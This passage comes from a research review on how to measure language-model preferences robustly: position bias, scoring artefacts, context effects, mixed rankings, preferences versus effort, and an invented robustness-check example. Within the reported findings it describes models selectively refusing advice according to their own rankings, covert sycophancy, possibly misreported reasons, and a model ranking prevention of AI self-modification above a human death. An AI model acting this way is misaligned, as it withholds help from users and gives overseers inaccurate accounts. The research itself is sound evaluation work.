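Subtraction can also underestimate the effect of order, because an item that flips by chance can't be counted again if order also affects it. This may partly explain why the excess for shuffled answer options shrank from about five points at temperature zero to about two at higher temperatures.

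The flip rate expected from chance alone is less certain for the other commercial models. The Claude and ChatGPT models ran with their normal randomness because their APIs rejected the temperature setting. In a smaller check, three runs of the same input disagreed 6% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% of the time for ChatGPT 5.5. But when Paruchuri and colleagues took the majority answer from three runs of each order, the flip rates of the six commercial models changed by no more than four points. If chance had caused most of the flips, majority voting should have removed more of them. The open models ran on the team's own hardware and always took the most probable token, so their repeated answers should rarely differ, and chance is unlikely to explain their much higher flip rates.

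### When reordering changes the question

Many questions in Mantis-Eval, one of the two image datasets, referred to an image by its position. If a question asks what is on the table in the second image, swapping the images changes the correct answer, so a model should change its answer too. Paruchuri and colleagues removed 52 of the 70 Mantis-Eval items for this reason, and five of the 200 from MedFrameQA. The average for image sets weights the two datasets equally, so each of the 18 remaining Mantis-Eval items counts for nearly three percentage points of a model's score.

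*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered standard benchmark questions with typing errors, stray characters, extra context and paraphrasing, then used a model to judge whether each altered question still contained everything needed to answer it. Of those judged, 99.8% did, and three experts reviewed samples of the riskiest changes. Altered meaning is therefore unlikely to explain why the most harmful word-level change, such as a typing error, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5.

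Each of these figures is also the largest drop among several changes, and the largest drop tends to grow as researchers try more changes. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat the share of variation they attribute to prompts as an upper bound.

### Equivalent answers that count as different

In the test with mixed text and images, many answers were whole paragraphs, which a model rarely words the same way twice. When Paruchuri and colleagues compared the exact wording, the flip rate was between 81% and 99%. When they instead used Gemini Pro to judge whether the six answers to each question meant the same thing, the flip rate fell by 10 to 90 points, depending on the model and dataset. The 50% average in the table above comes from these judgements.

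In a check of the judge on 181 questions with short correct answers, the judged flip rate for the two Gemini models was 5 to 11 points higher than the rate at which their answers changed between right and wrong. Some gap is reasonable, since a change from one wrong answer to another also counts as a flip.

For the evidence passages and ranked documents, the audit compared short answers as text after some tidying. This could still count "the US" and "the United States" as different answers, so those flip rates may be somewhat too high. But better matching doesn't always make much difference. Sarkar asked 11 models to list the rules and sections in 19 instruction files, three times per file. The average overlap between two lists was 22% when names had to match exactly and 25% after he standardised them.

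The scoring rule can change a result greatly even when the model's outputs stay the same. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) scored one set of answers from Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, with two rules from the same benchmark. Its accuracy was 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the correct answer and 80.0% when only the start had to match. Differences this large were rare, and the median gap for the affected models was 1.3 points.

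### Twelve templates and two ways of scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring explains much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies attributed to models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in their instructions and answer formats, such as whether options were labelled with letters or numbers.

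Hua and colleagues compared traditional scoring methods with a model acting as judge, which saw the question, the correct answer and the written reply. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method was likelihood scoring, in which the software counts the option the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer, without having the model write a reply. For most open-ended questions, the software extracted an answer from the reply by fixed rules or counted the words the reply shared with the correct answer.

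Under likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from two templates.

| Benchmark | Traditional scoring | Model as judge |
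|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods. Rankings on GPQA Diamond remained unstable even with the judge. The paper's main figure for that benchmark is 0.90, but it includes three commercial models. Adding stronger models probably makes the ranking easier to reproduce. On MATH, the traditional scorer could already recognise equivalent expressions, and switching to a judge made almost no difference.

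In the multiple-choice tests, switching away from likelihood scoring also let the models write a reply, so the results don't show that likelihood scoring had misread answers the models had already given. Berriche and colleagues found that neither method is always better. On a cybersecurity benchmark, Gemma 4 scored 86.6% with likelihood scoring and 45.7% when software extracted its written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with likelihood scoring and 85.9% with extraction. The median gap for the affected models was 2.8 points. Some preference studies, including Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' work on survey questions, infer a model's choice from the probabilities of the answer letters, so they have the same weakness.

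Stable averages can also hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. These changes largely cancelled out in the average. The average is enough to compare two models' overall accuracy, but it can't show whether a model would choose the same task or follow the same source when a user words the request differently.

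### Does the judge have biases of its own?

The same model can look stable to a judge that readily accepts different answers as equivalent and unstable to a strict one. A low flip rate from a judge is therefore convincing only if someone has checked the judge. Hua and colleagues found that their judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed closely with the human markers.

Romanou and colleagues also replaced the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge, which made little difference for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Its average accuracy was also slightly lower under its own judgement (95.1% against 95.9%), so it did not favour itself in this test. Romanou and colleagues note that other researchers have found that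 judges prefer their own output.

Paruchuri and colleagues measured how well their Gemini judge agreed with ChatGPT 5.4-mini, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The score was 0.81 for answers written by ChatGPT models, 0.73 for Gemini's and 0.59 for Claude's. They attribute Claude's low score partly to the fact that its answers rarely differed in meaning, which makes chance agreement more likely. They did not compare the judge with people.

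Judging replies is probably harder in a test of preferences. Hua and colleagues' judge only had to compare each reply with a known correct answer. If a model writes that it would enjoy either task but might begin with the poem, a judge has to decide whether that counts as choosing the poem, without a correct answer to compare it with.

### Showing that a change makes no difference

A small or noisy test can miss a large effect, so failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is small. The researcher chooses a margin within which a difference would not matter. One test must rule out a true difference above the margin's upper limit, and another must rule out one below its lower limit. Researchers usually do this by checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

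*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) applied equivalence tests to eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with a margin of two percentage points either way. It compared a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt that cast the model as an expert, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three prompts, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also passed all nine equivalence tests. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, passed none, so their lack of a significant difference was not evidence that the prompt had no effect.

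After the answer options were shuffled, GPT-5 got three questions wrong that it had previously got right, and two right that it had got wrong. Its score changed by −0.1 points, with a 90% interval from about −0.5 to +0.3, well inside the margin. The 7-billion-parameter model got 150 questions newly wrong and 158 newly right. Its score changed by only +0.8 points, but the interval runs from about −2.0 to +3.6, so the data are compatible with both no change and a gain of more than three points.

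Much of the small model's variation was unrelated to order. When Ku asked each question five times in exactly the same form, the small model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

Equal accuracy before and after a shuffle is weak evidence against position bias. A random shuffle moves the correct answer into a favoured position about as often as it moves it out of one, so the gains and losses would roughly cancel even in a strongly biased model. Only five of GPT-5's 1,037 results changed, which is better evidence against bias. Ku also found that no model chose any letter significantly more often than the others.

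The margin has to suit the claim. Two points of accuracy is a strict standard for an exam where every question has a right answer. In a preference test, the researcher would have to decide how far the share of choices could move before the conclusion changed.

### Factual questions and questions of belief

The template and law-school studies got their reassuring results from questions with correct answers. If a model can identify the correct answer, that can keep its choice the same however the question is presented. Questions about opinions or values may have nothing comparable to keep the choice stable.

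Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared the two kinds of question directly, using three factual datasets, including MMLU, and three sets of belief-style items, including the World Values Survey. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero and made seven kinds of change to each prompt. They measured consistency as the share of a question's variants that received its most common answer.

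| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout and punctuation | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Belief-style answers were less consistent under every kind of change. The gap was largest when the options changed position and almost disappeared when only individual words changed.

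The figures for option order may be a scoring artefact. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted substitute labels back into the original options, but they don't say whether they also converted the chosen letters back after a shuffle. If they compared the letters themselves, a model that always chose the same content would appear to change its answer whenever that content moved. The low score on factual questions makes this more plausible, since a model that knows most of the answers should be consistent on most questions.

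Without the option-order row, the averages are 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for belief-style ones, which narrows the gap from 6.2 to 4.6 points. The largest remaining difference comes from layout and punctuation, which have no bearing on values.

The study doesn't establish the size of the gap for any particular model. It identifies the models only by family and doesn't measure how often answers change by chance. That rate could be higher for belief-style questions if the model's leading options are closer in probability. The scoring also counts every change of answer equally, so some of the extra inconsistency may be small shifts, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", rather than reversals of opinion.

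## Which preferences survive changes in the test?

Order, answer scales and rendering can create an apparent preference, but some measured preferences hold up under several changes to the test. Suppose a model chooses to write metaphors rather than sort words. It might make the same choice each time the question is repeated (repeatability), rank metaphors above sorting in a list of ten tasks (stability across formats), and still choose metaphors when asked while writing a news article (stability across contexts). The preference might also affect how well the model sorts words (influence on action). A preference can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

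### Tasks that models choose and then do

The best evidence for real preferences between tasks comes from the 20-model study by Wang and colleagues. They required each model to do the task it chose, and they estimated the effect of position separately.

One of their experiments gave models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, where the longer one had twice as many items. Three tasks were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and converting numbers to Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing metaphors, crossword clues and joke expansions of acronyms). A model might choose the shorter version because it tends to write less, so the team compared tedious and creative tasks at similar output lengths. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This gap grew with general capability among the nine models that always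 reason (correlation 0.83). Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. Another possible explanation is the risk of mistakes, since the tedious tasks had answers that could be wrong. A model has more chances to make an error when sorting 160 words than when sorting 80, whereas a metaphor is rarely incorrect.

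In the Quora experiment, 180 of the 200 questions came from people. The team made the other 20, the "leisure" questions, by letting models write about anything they liked and then having Llama 3.3 70B invent a question that each piece of writing would answer. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all nine categories of human questions, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgements scored low with all 20 models. The leisure result may be confounded, because only the leisure questions were written by a language model, and Laurito and colleagues found that models tend to favour model-written text. The team did tell Llama to imitate casual human questions, which should have reduced the difference.

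The models also agreed with one another. For a typical pair of models, the rank correlation was 0.79 across the ten question categories and 0.53 across nine sectors of professional work. Among the sectors, scientific and technical services came top and real estate came bottom. Position bias can't explain this agreement, because the team randomised the order and different models favoured different positions.

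Wang and colleagues had the models label 514 questions on 15 features, then estimated how much each feature affected a question's appeal with the others held constant. A high chance that an honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points, or odds of about 6 to 1 against choosing it over an otherwise similar question. Explicit obscenity lowered the score by 463 points, or about 14 to 1. A high potential to be helpful raised it by 204 points.

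The team describes the avoidance of unwelcome truths as covert sycophancy, but the experiment measured only which question a model picked, not whether it would have answered the other one honestly. Another weakness is that the main analysis used each model's own labels. If training has made a model cautious about a subject, the model may both label a question as uncomfortable and avoid it. When the team instead used the most common label among the 20 models, the main pattern remained, but the individual effects correlated only moderately with the original ones (r = 0.64).

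More capable models made fewer circular choices, with a correlation of −0.67 on the Quora questions, but position bias affects these counts. The evidence that more capable models have stronger preferences is more convincing, because the team calculated strength after removing the effect of position. More capable models had choice probabilities further from 50% on both the Quora questions (r = 0.51) and the work tasks (r = 0.55). Stronger preferences would by themselves reduce circular choices. A model that picks at random once from each pair of three options will produce a circle a quarter of the time, while a model that strongly prefers some options to others, with large differences between all three, will almost never produce one.

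### Preferences for numbers, names and sounds

A tendency can be repeatable but have little to do with what the options mean. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of numbers, common first names and invented city names. They presented each of 200 pairs in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, such as "Which of the two names do you find more appealing?" The table shows how often the models chose the option with more of a given feature.

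| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Name starts with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
| Name more popular for babies in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Name has more soft sounds, as in "bouba" | 60% | 59% | 53% | 62% | 60% |
| Name comes earlier in the alphabet | 59% | 54% | 50% | 54% | 55% |
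| Name is longer | 48% | 56% | 51% | 53% | 50% |

The first three tendencies are strong in most of the models. The evidence on soft sounds is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Blumer and colleagues ran simulations that put the names in a random order and let the higher-placed name win every comparison. In one of them, names with more soft sounds won 58% of the time by chance. Length made no clear difference for first names, but the models tended to avoid longer city names.

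Raw win rates can also hide the effect of a feature. Multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of ordinary comparisons, depending on the model, but they won 81% to 85% when the pairs were built to match as closely as possible on other features. They probably did worse in the ordinary pairs because the models also favoured primes and numbers with larger digit sums, and multiples of ten are never prime and tend to have smaller digit sums.

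Alphabetical order had little effect on choices between names overall, but it dominated Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices when the question was "which one would you put first?" With the same wording, only 0.2% of its choices between numbers contradicted the best-fitting ranking, compared with about a third when the question was which number it would "personally fancy". The model probably treated "put first" as a request to sort. Highly consistent choices can therefore come from a simple rule that has nothing to do with which option is better.

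Whether these tendencies are artefacts depends on what the test asks. Parents choose a baby name partly for its sound, so in a test about baby names, a preference for names that start with a vowel is an ordinary preference. In a test of which charity deserves a donation, the same preference would be an artefact, because the name only identifies the charity. The spelling or sound of country names could also distort a ranking of countries. However, GPT-4o's scores stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions, which changed the spelling and sound of many country names, so these features are unlikely to explain much of its ranking of lives.

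### Asking about the same options in another format

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured the preferences of five frontier models in two formats. The models compared 72 potential donation recipients in pairs, five times per pair, and ranked 36 of them in a single list. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in all five models. When told to rank the recipients alphabetically, the models did so almost perfectly, and that order was unrelated to their preference rankings, so they weren't just listing names in a convenient order. Slama and colleagues withheld the models' names, so readers can't tie the finding to particular versions.

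This seems to conflict with Hung's finding that most of what distinguished one model's ranking from another's changed with the format. This may be partly because Hung's formats were less alike, since they included exchange rates as well as choices. The two studies also measured different things. If every model ranks a famine-relief charity above a yacht club in every format, that stable preference raises the correlations in Slama and colleagues' study but adds nothing to Hung's measure, which covers only the differences between models. A model's ranking can therefore be stable mainly where it agrees with other models' rankings.

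### Changing the task around the choice

Models usually make choices as part of some other task, not in response to an isolated question about their preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied this surrounding task, which they call the deployment context, while keeping the comparison the same. The model chose between two options for a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. A neutral condition gave only the question. In every condition, the model could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

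The first experiment compared 15 countries on four subjective traits, such as having "better vibes", and two factual ones, life expectancy and democracy. It covered Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each model and trait, the researchers tested every pair of contexts and found a significant difference in 37% of 300 comparisons. They repeated the test on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded questions and with different temperatures. Rewording made a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons and temperature in 8 of 150. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 1.5 and 7.5 significant differences respectively, so there is little sign that either had an effect.

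The context also shifted all five models in the same direction. Relative to its own average, each model ranked countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script and countries of the Global North higher in the neutral condition. A bare question is therefore also a context, perhaps an unusual one, and most of the preference studies described so far used bare questions.

In the second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including lives saved, sums of money, animals rescued and changes to the model itself. The overall ranking was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. This is possible because catastrophes such as nuclear war keep roughly the same place in any context, while outcomes of similar value trade places. The average shift was 2.5 places.

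A shift of a few places in the ranking can still reverse a comparison that matters for safety. When the task was a school essay, for six of seven world regions Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. A safety test that used only the neutral question would have missed this.

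Exchange rates between outcomes also changed with context. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one score by the other in each of the five contexts, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure somewhat overstates the effect of context, because sampling error would separate the highest of five estimates from the lowest even if context had no effect. Between two contexts, the ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

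Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. This is compatible with the finding that more capable models make fewer circular choices, because a model can rank the options consistently within each context but differently between contexts.

Some of the shifts may be reasonable. A scriptwriter and an essayist write for different audiences, so they could sensibly disagree about which country is "cooler". A country's life expectancy doesn't depend on the audience, yet 31% of the comparisons on the two factual traits also showed significant differences. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a change in the model's own preference from a change in what it infers the user wants.

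What models do in open-ended tasks also depends on the setting. When Wang and colleagues invited their 20 models to write about anything, the results were very similar, and an annotating model labelled 84% of the 400 pieces "contemplative". The same models behaved less alike when they had free time with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

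### Several rankings in one model

A model whose choices don't fit one ranking may still have stable preferences, if it has several rankings and uses a different one on different occasions. Suppose a model has three rankings of the options A, B and C, and follows each a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The combined choices are circular, although every ranking behind them is consistent.

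Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for this pattern in seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In two subjective tasks, the models chose the funnier joke and which person a runaway car should sacrifice, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In two factual tasks, they chose the larger US city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders, under four wordings and with random labels.

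If a model has one ranking with independent random noise, its choices should satisfy a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If it chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule more often than sampling error could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed, so changes in the prompt can't be the whole cause.

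The researchers then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models:

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))]

Here π_k is the share of choices that follow ranking k, θ_ik is the score of option i in that ranking, and α_k is the share of that ranking's choices that are random. The researchers counted the rankings by taking the exponential of the entropy of the shares π_k. Two equally common rankings count as 2, and a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4. The table gives the counts for four of the models.

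| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64 (unreliable fit) | 2.99 | 4.08 |

The mixture of rankings usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. This supports the view that a model's preferences lie somewhere between a fixed set of values and noise. If a model protects children on most occasions and doctors on the rest, its average ranking may not match any single answer a user receives.

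More than one ranking doesn't necessarily mean more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B used several rankings for city populations, which have a correct order. Two of them, with a combined share of 41%, placed Denver third, and the most common one placed it 41st. Denver is actually 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it could also produce some of the apparent disagreement about moral dilemmas. A mixture of rankings also can't fully explain the circular choices, because in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit needed essentially one ranking but the choices still broke the transitivity rule. The researchers note that noise shared between comparisons could look like extra rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

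Deployment context might affect a model's preferences by changing how often it uses each ranking. For example, the model could use one ranking more often for a Reddit post and another for a school essay. Chawla and colleagues didn't vary the context, so this is a guess.

### From choosing to acting

Slama and colleagues also tested whether their models' rankings predicted other behaviour, without telling the models to act on their preferences. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to, the model's advice correlated with its ranking at 0.94 to 0.98. This is a fairly easy test of whether preferences influence action, because the ranking and the advice both came from asking the model to choose between pairs of the same recipients. The result may mostly show that the preference is stable across formats.

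Refusal is a more distinct behaviour. All five models more often refused to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. The reasons they gave also changed. Three of the models described the donation as a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving their most-preferred recipients, compared with 51% to 61% of those involving their least-preferred.

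The models' preferences had much smaller effects on the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The differences were under one percentage point. On multi-step research and computer-security tasks, the team found no effect, but these tests were too small to detect a modest one.

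Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested effort more directly. They used DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They had each model choose between outcomes in pairs and fitted a ranking. Then they asked it to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a specified outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three model judges picked the better entry after seeing the entries in both orders, but they did not see the promised outcomes. The researchers used the same method to compare other changes to the prompt.

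| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Share of comparisons won (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the model ranks high | Reward it ranks low | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

Preferred rewards made no detectable difference to the models' work, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task improved significantly. An appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28, so the models could do better. A larger gap between the rewards in the model's ranking didn't help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. The interval excludes an average win rate above about 54%, which rules out a large effect but not one as small as Slama and colleagues found.

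One explanation is that the models didn't treat the sponsor's promise as real. The same kind of promise did lower the quality of the work when the outcome was harmful, which is some evidence against this. But developers had probably trained the models to avoid those harmful causes, and such training might reduce quality whenever a prompt mentions them. Slama and colleagues suggest instead that training to be helpful makes a model work about equally hard for any user, whatever it prefers.

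### Why accurate prediction is not enough

Zhou and Ackerman's fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on pairs left out of the fitting, yet they had no bearing on effort. Both results are possible because the left-out pairs used the same format as the rest, so any rule a model followed in choosing between outcomes would apply to them too. In three of the four sets of outcomes, for example, each option combined a group with a number of lives, such as 60 giant pandas. A model that usually chose the larger number would be easy to predict, whether or not saving pandas affected anything else it did. Predicting left-out choices can therefore show that a ranking summarises choices well, but finding out whether the ranking matters for writing requires measuring the quality of the writing.

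Predicting a model's choices accurately also doesn't reveal the reasons for them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between options with four graded attributes, such as the efficacy and safety of a drug. A simple statistical model predicted 80.4% of new choices. But the attribute that mattered most in its calculation matched the one the language model named as most important only 61% of the time. Either the language models misreported their reasons, or the statistical model predicted their choices correctly despite partly misrepresenting what drove them.

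A model's apparent preferences can also change when the test moves from one-off decisions to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from one-off decisions with those inferred from strategic games. The one-off decisions implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both.

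*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some contrary evidence on effort. It reports that models' persistence in a multi-step task leading to a donation depends on who will receive the money. Persistence and quality are different measures, so a model could give up sooner on a cause it ranks low and still write equally good essays for every sponsor.

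## How should a robustness check be designed?

A robustness check repeats a preference test under other setups to find out whether the conclusion depends on details that should not matter. In the following example, where all the numbers are invented, a researcher wants to know whether a model prefers writing metaphors (task X) to sorting words (task Y). In a quick trial that always listed metaphors first, the model chose them about nine times in ten.

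### Stating the claim and its range

"The model prefers metaphors" is too vague to check because it doesn't specify the model, tasks or circumstances. A testable claim would specify the model version and access settings. The claim might be that when the model must pick one of two tasks and do it, it picks a metaphor task over a sorting task of similar length more than 55% of the time, averaged over both task orders and ordinary English wordings of the request.

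A claim tested only in English doesn't cover requests in other languages, however many times the test is repeated. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. Each model's answers were very similar across runs in the same language, but switching the language raised its scores on some traits and lowered them on others.

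The researcher also has to decide whether the claim is about the particular tasks in the test or about metaphor and sorting tasks in general. Most claims about preferences are of the general kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two figures can differ, and the second has a larger margin of error.

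### Listing the changes that should not matter

Before running anything, the researcher lists the features to vary and writes down why each should or should not affect the choice.

| Change to the test | Should it matter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two tasks | no | a task is no better for coming first |
| Labels A and B, or P and Q | no | the letters carry no information about the tasks |
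| "Pick one task" or "Choose one task" | no | the two requests mean the same |
| Allowing the answer "neither" | possibly | the model can now express indifference or dislike |
| Asking for reasons before the choice | possibly | the model may decide differently after reasoning |
| Doubling the list of words to sort | yes | the task itself has changed |

Only the first three changes belong in a single average. The researcher can still test the next two, but should report them as separate conditions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) similarly counts different wordings as versions of one test only if the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method stay the same.

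### Matched pairs, then crossed features

In a matched pair, two prompts are identical except for one feature, so a difference in the answers beyond chance must come from that feature. The instructions must stay in the same place. When researchers swapped an image and a text but let the instructions move with the text, the apparent effect of order reversed.

To find out whether two features interact, the researcher needs to cross them, meaning test every combination, because changing one feature at a time can't show an interaction. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) crossed four sets of option labels, four ways of separating a label from its option and three ways of separating the options, for a total of 48 formats. It also rotated the options to control for order. A smaller study could cross only the two or three features with the largest effects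 in the matched pairs.

In the invented example, the researcher crosses order with labels, which gives four cells. The test uses 50 pairs of tasks, each with a different subject for the metaphors and a different list of words. The model answers each pair ten times in each cell, for a total of 2,000 draws. The table shows how often the model chooses metaphors.

| | Labels A and B | Labels P and Q |
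|---|---|---|
| Metaphors listed first | 90% | 86% |
| Metaphors listed second | 40% | 36% |

Separating the effect of place from that of the letter would take further cells in which the list begins with B or Q.

### Controls

The variation among the ten repeats is the noise floor for every other comparison. The researcher should run the trials from all cells in a single random order, so that a change in the company's servers or a hidden date in the prompt doesn't affect one cell more than another.

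The model should also attempt each task alone, in case it avoids sorting because it can't sort long lists. In a conflict test, the equivalent step is to give the model each source separately.

A third control offers two copies of the same metaphor task, like the identical stockings. It reveals any effect of the setup and also tests the statistical model that the researcher will use later. If the position effect is the same for all pairs, the position term calculated below implies that the model being tested should choose the first copy about 78% of the time. A very different result would mean that the position effect varies with the options.

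Finally, the researcher needs a rule for replies that contain no choice. Shao and colleagues set the number of retries in advance and treated the remaining non-answers as a separate result. These made up 13% of all items, ranging from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Dropping them would have meant comparing Gemini's answers on 98% of the items with DeepSeek's on 62%.

### Reporting every cell before averaging

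The four cells in the example would support different conclusions depending on how the researcher used them:

- A study that always listed metaphors first would report that the model chose them 88% of the time, a strong preference for metaphors.
- A study that always listed them second would report 38%, a moderate preference for sorting.
- A simple average of the four cells gives 63% for metaphors.
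- Averaging the log-odds gives 0.76, or 68% for metaphors.

The log-odds in the four cells are 2.20, 1.82, −0.41 and −0.58. Their average, 0.76, is the estimated preference. The average is 2.01 when metaphors come first and −0.49 when they come second. Half the difference, 1.25, is the position term.

So the model prefers metaphors, but position affects its choice more than the task does, and it usually picks whichever task comes first. Under the rule for detecting position lock, this pair would count as locked, since the most common answer is the first label in both orders. A reader who saw only the 63% might assume that the model mildly preferred metaphors in every setup.

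The labels matter much less. Switching from A and B to P and Q lowers the share by four percentage points in both orders, so label and order don't seem to interact. In log-odds, though, the drop is 0.38 when metaphors come first and 0.17 when they come second. This difference of 0.21 could easily be chance, since its standard error is at least 0.24 in this example. But whether two features interact can depend on the scale, so the researcher should choose the scale beforehand.

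A cell in which the model always makes the same choice has infinite log-odds, so the simple calculation fails. The usual solution is to fit one logistic regression to all the draws, with terms for the preference, the position and the labels, and a mild penalty on extreme values. The regression can also include a separate intercept for each item, as in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), so that repeated answers to one prompt don't count as independent evidence. A similar approach works for more complicated choices, such as those in strategic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* estimates what a model values together with its tendencies to repeat earlier actions, plan only one step ahead or choose at random. The values estimated from one game had some power to predict choices in the others.

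### Resampling items, not draws

The 2,000 draws in the example come from only 50 pairs of tasks. If the subject of one pair's metaphor task makes the model more likely to choose it, it will do so in all 40 draws for that pair. A margin of error calculated as if the draws were independent will therefore be too small for a claim about metaphor tasks in general.

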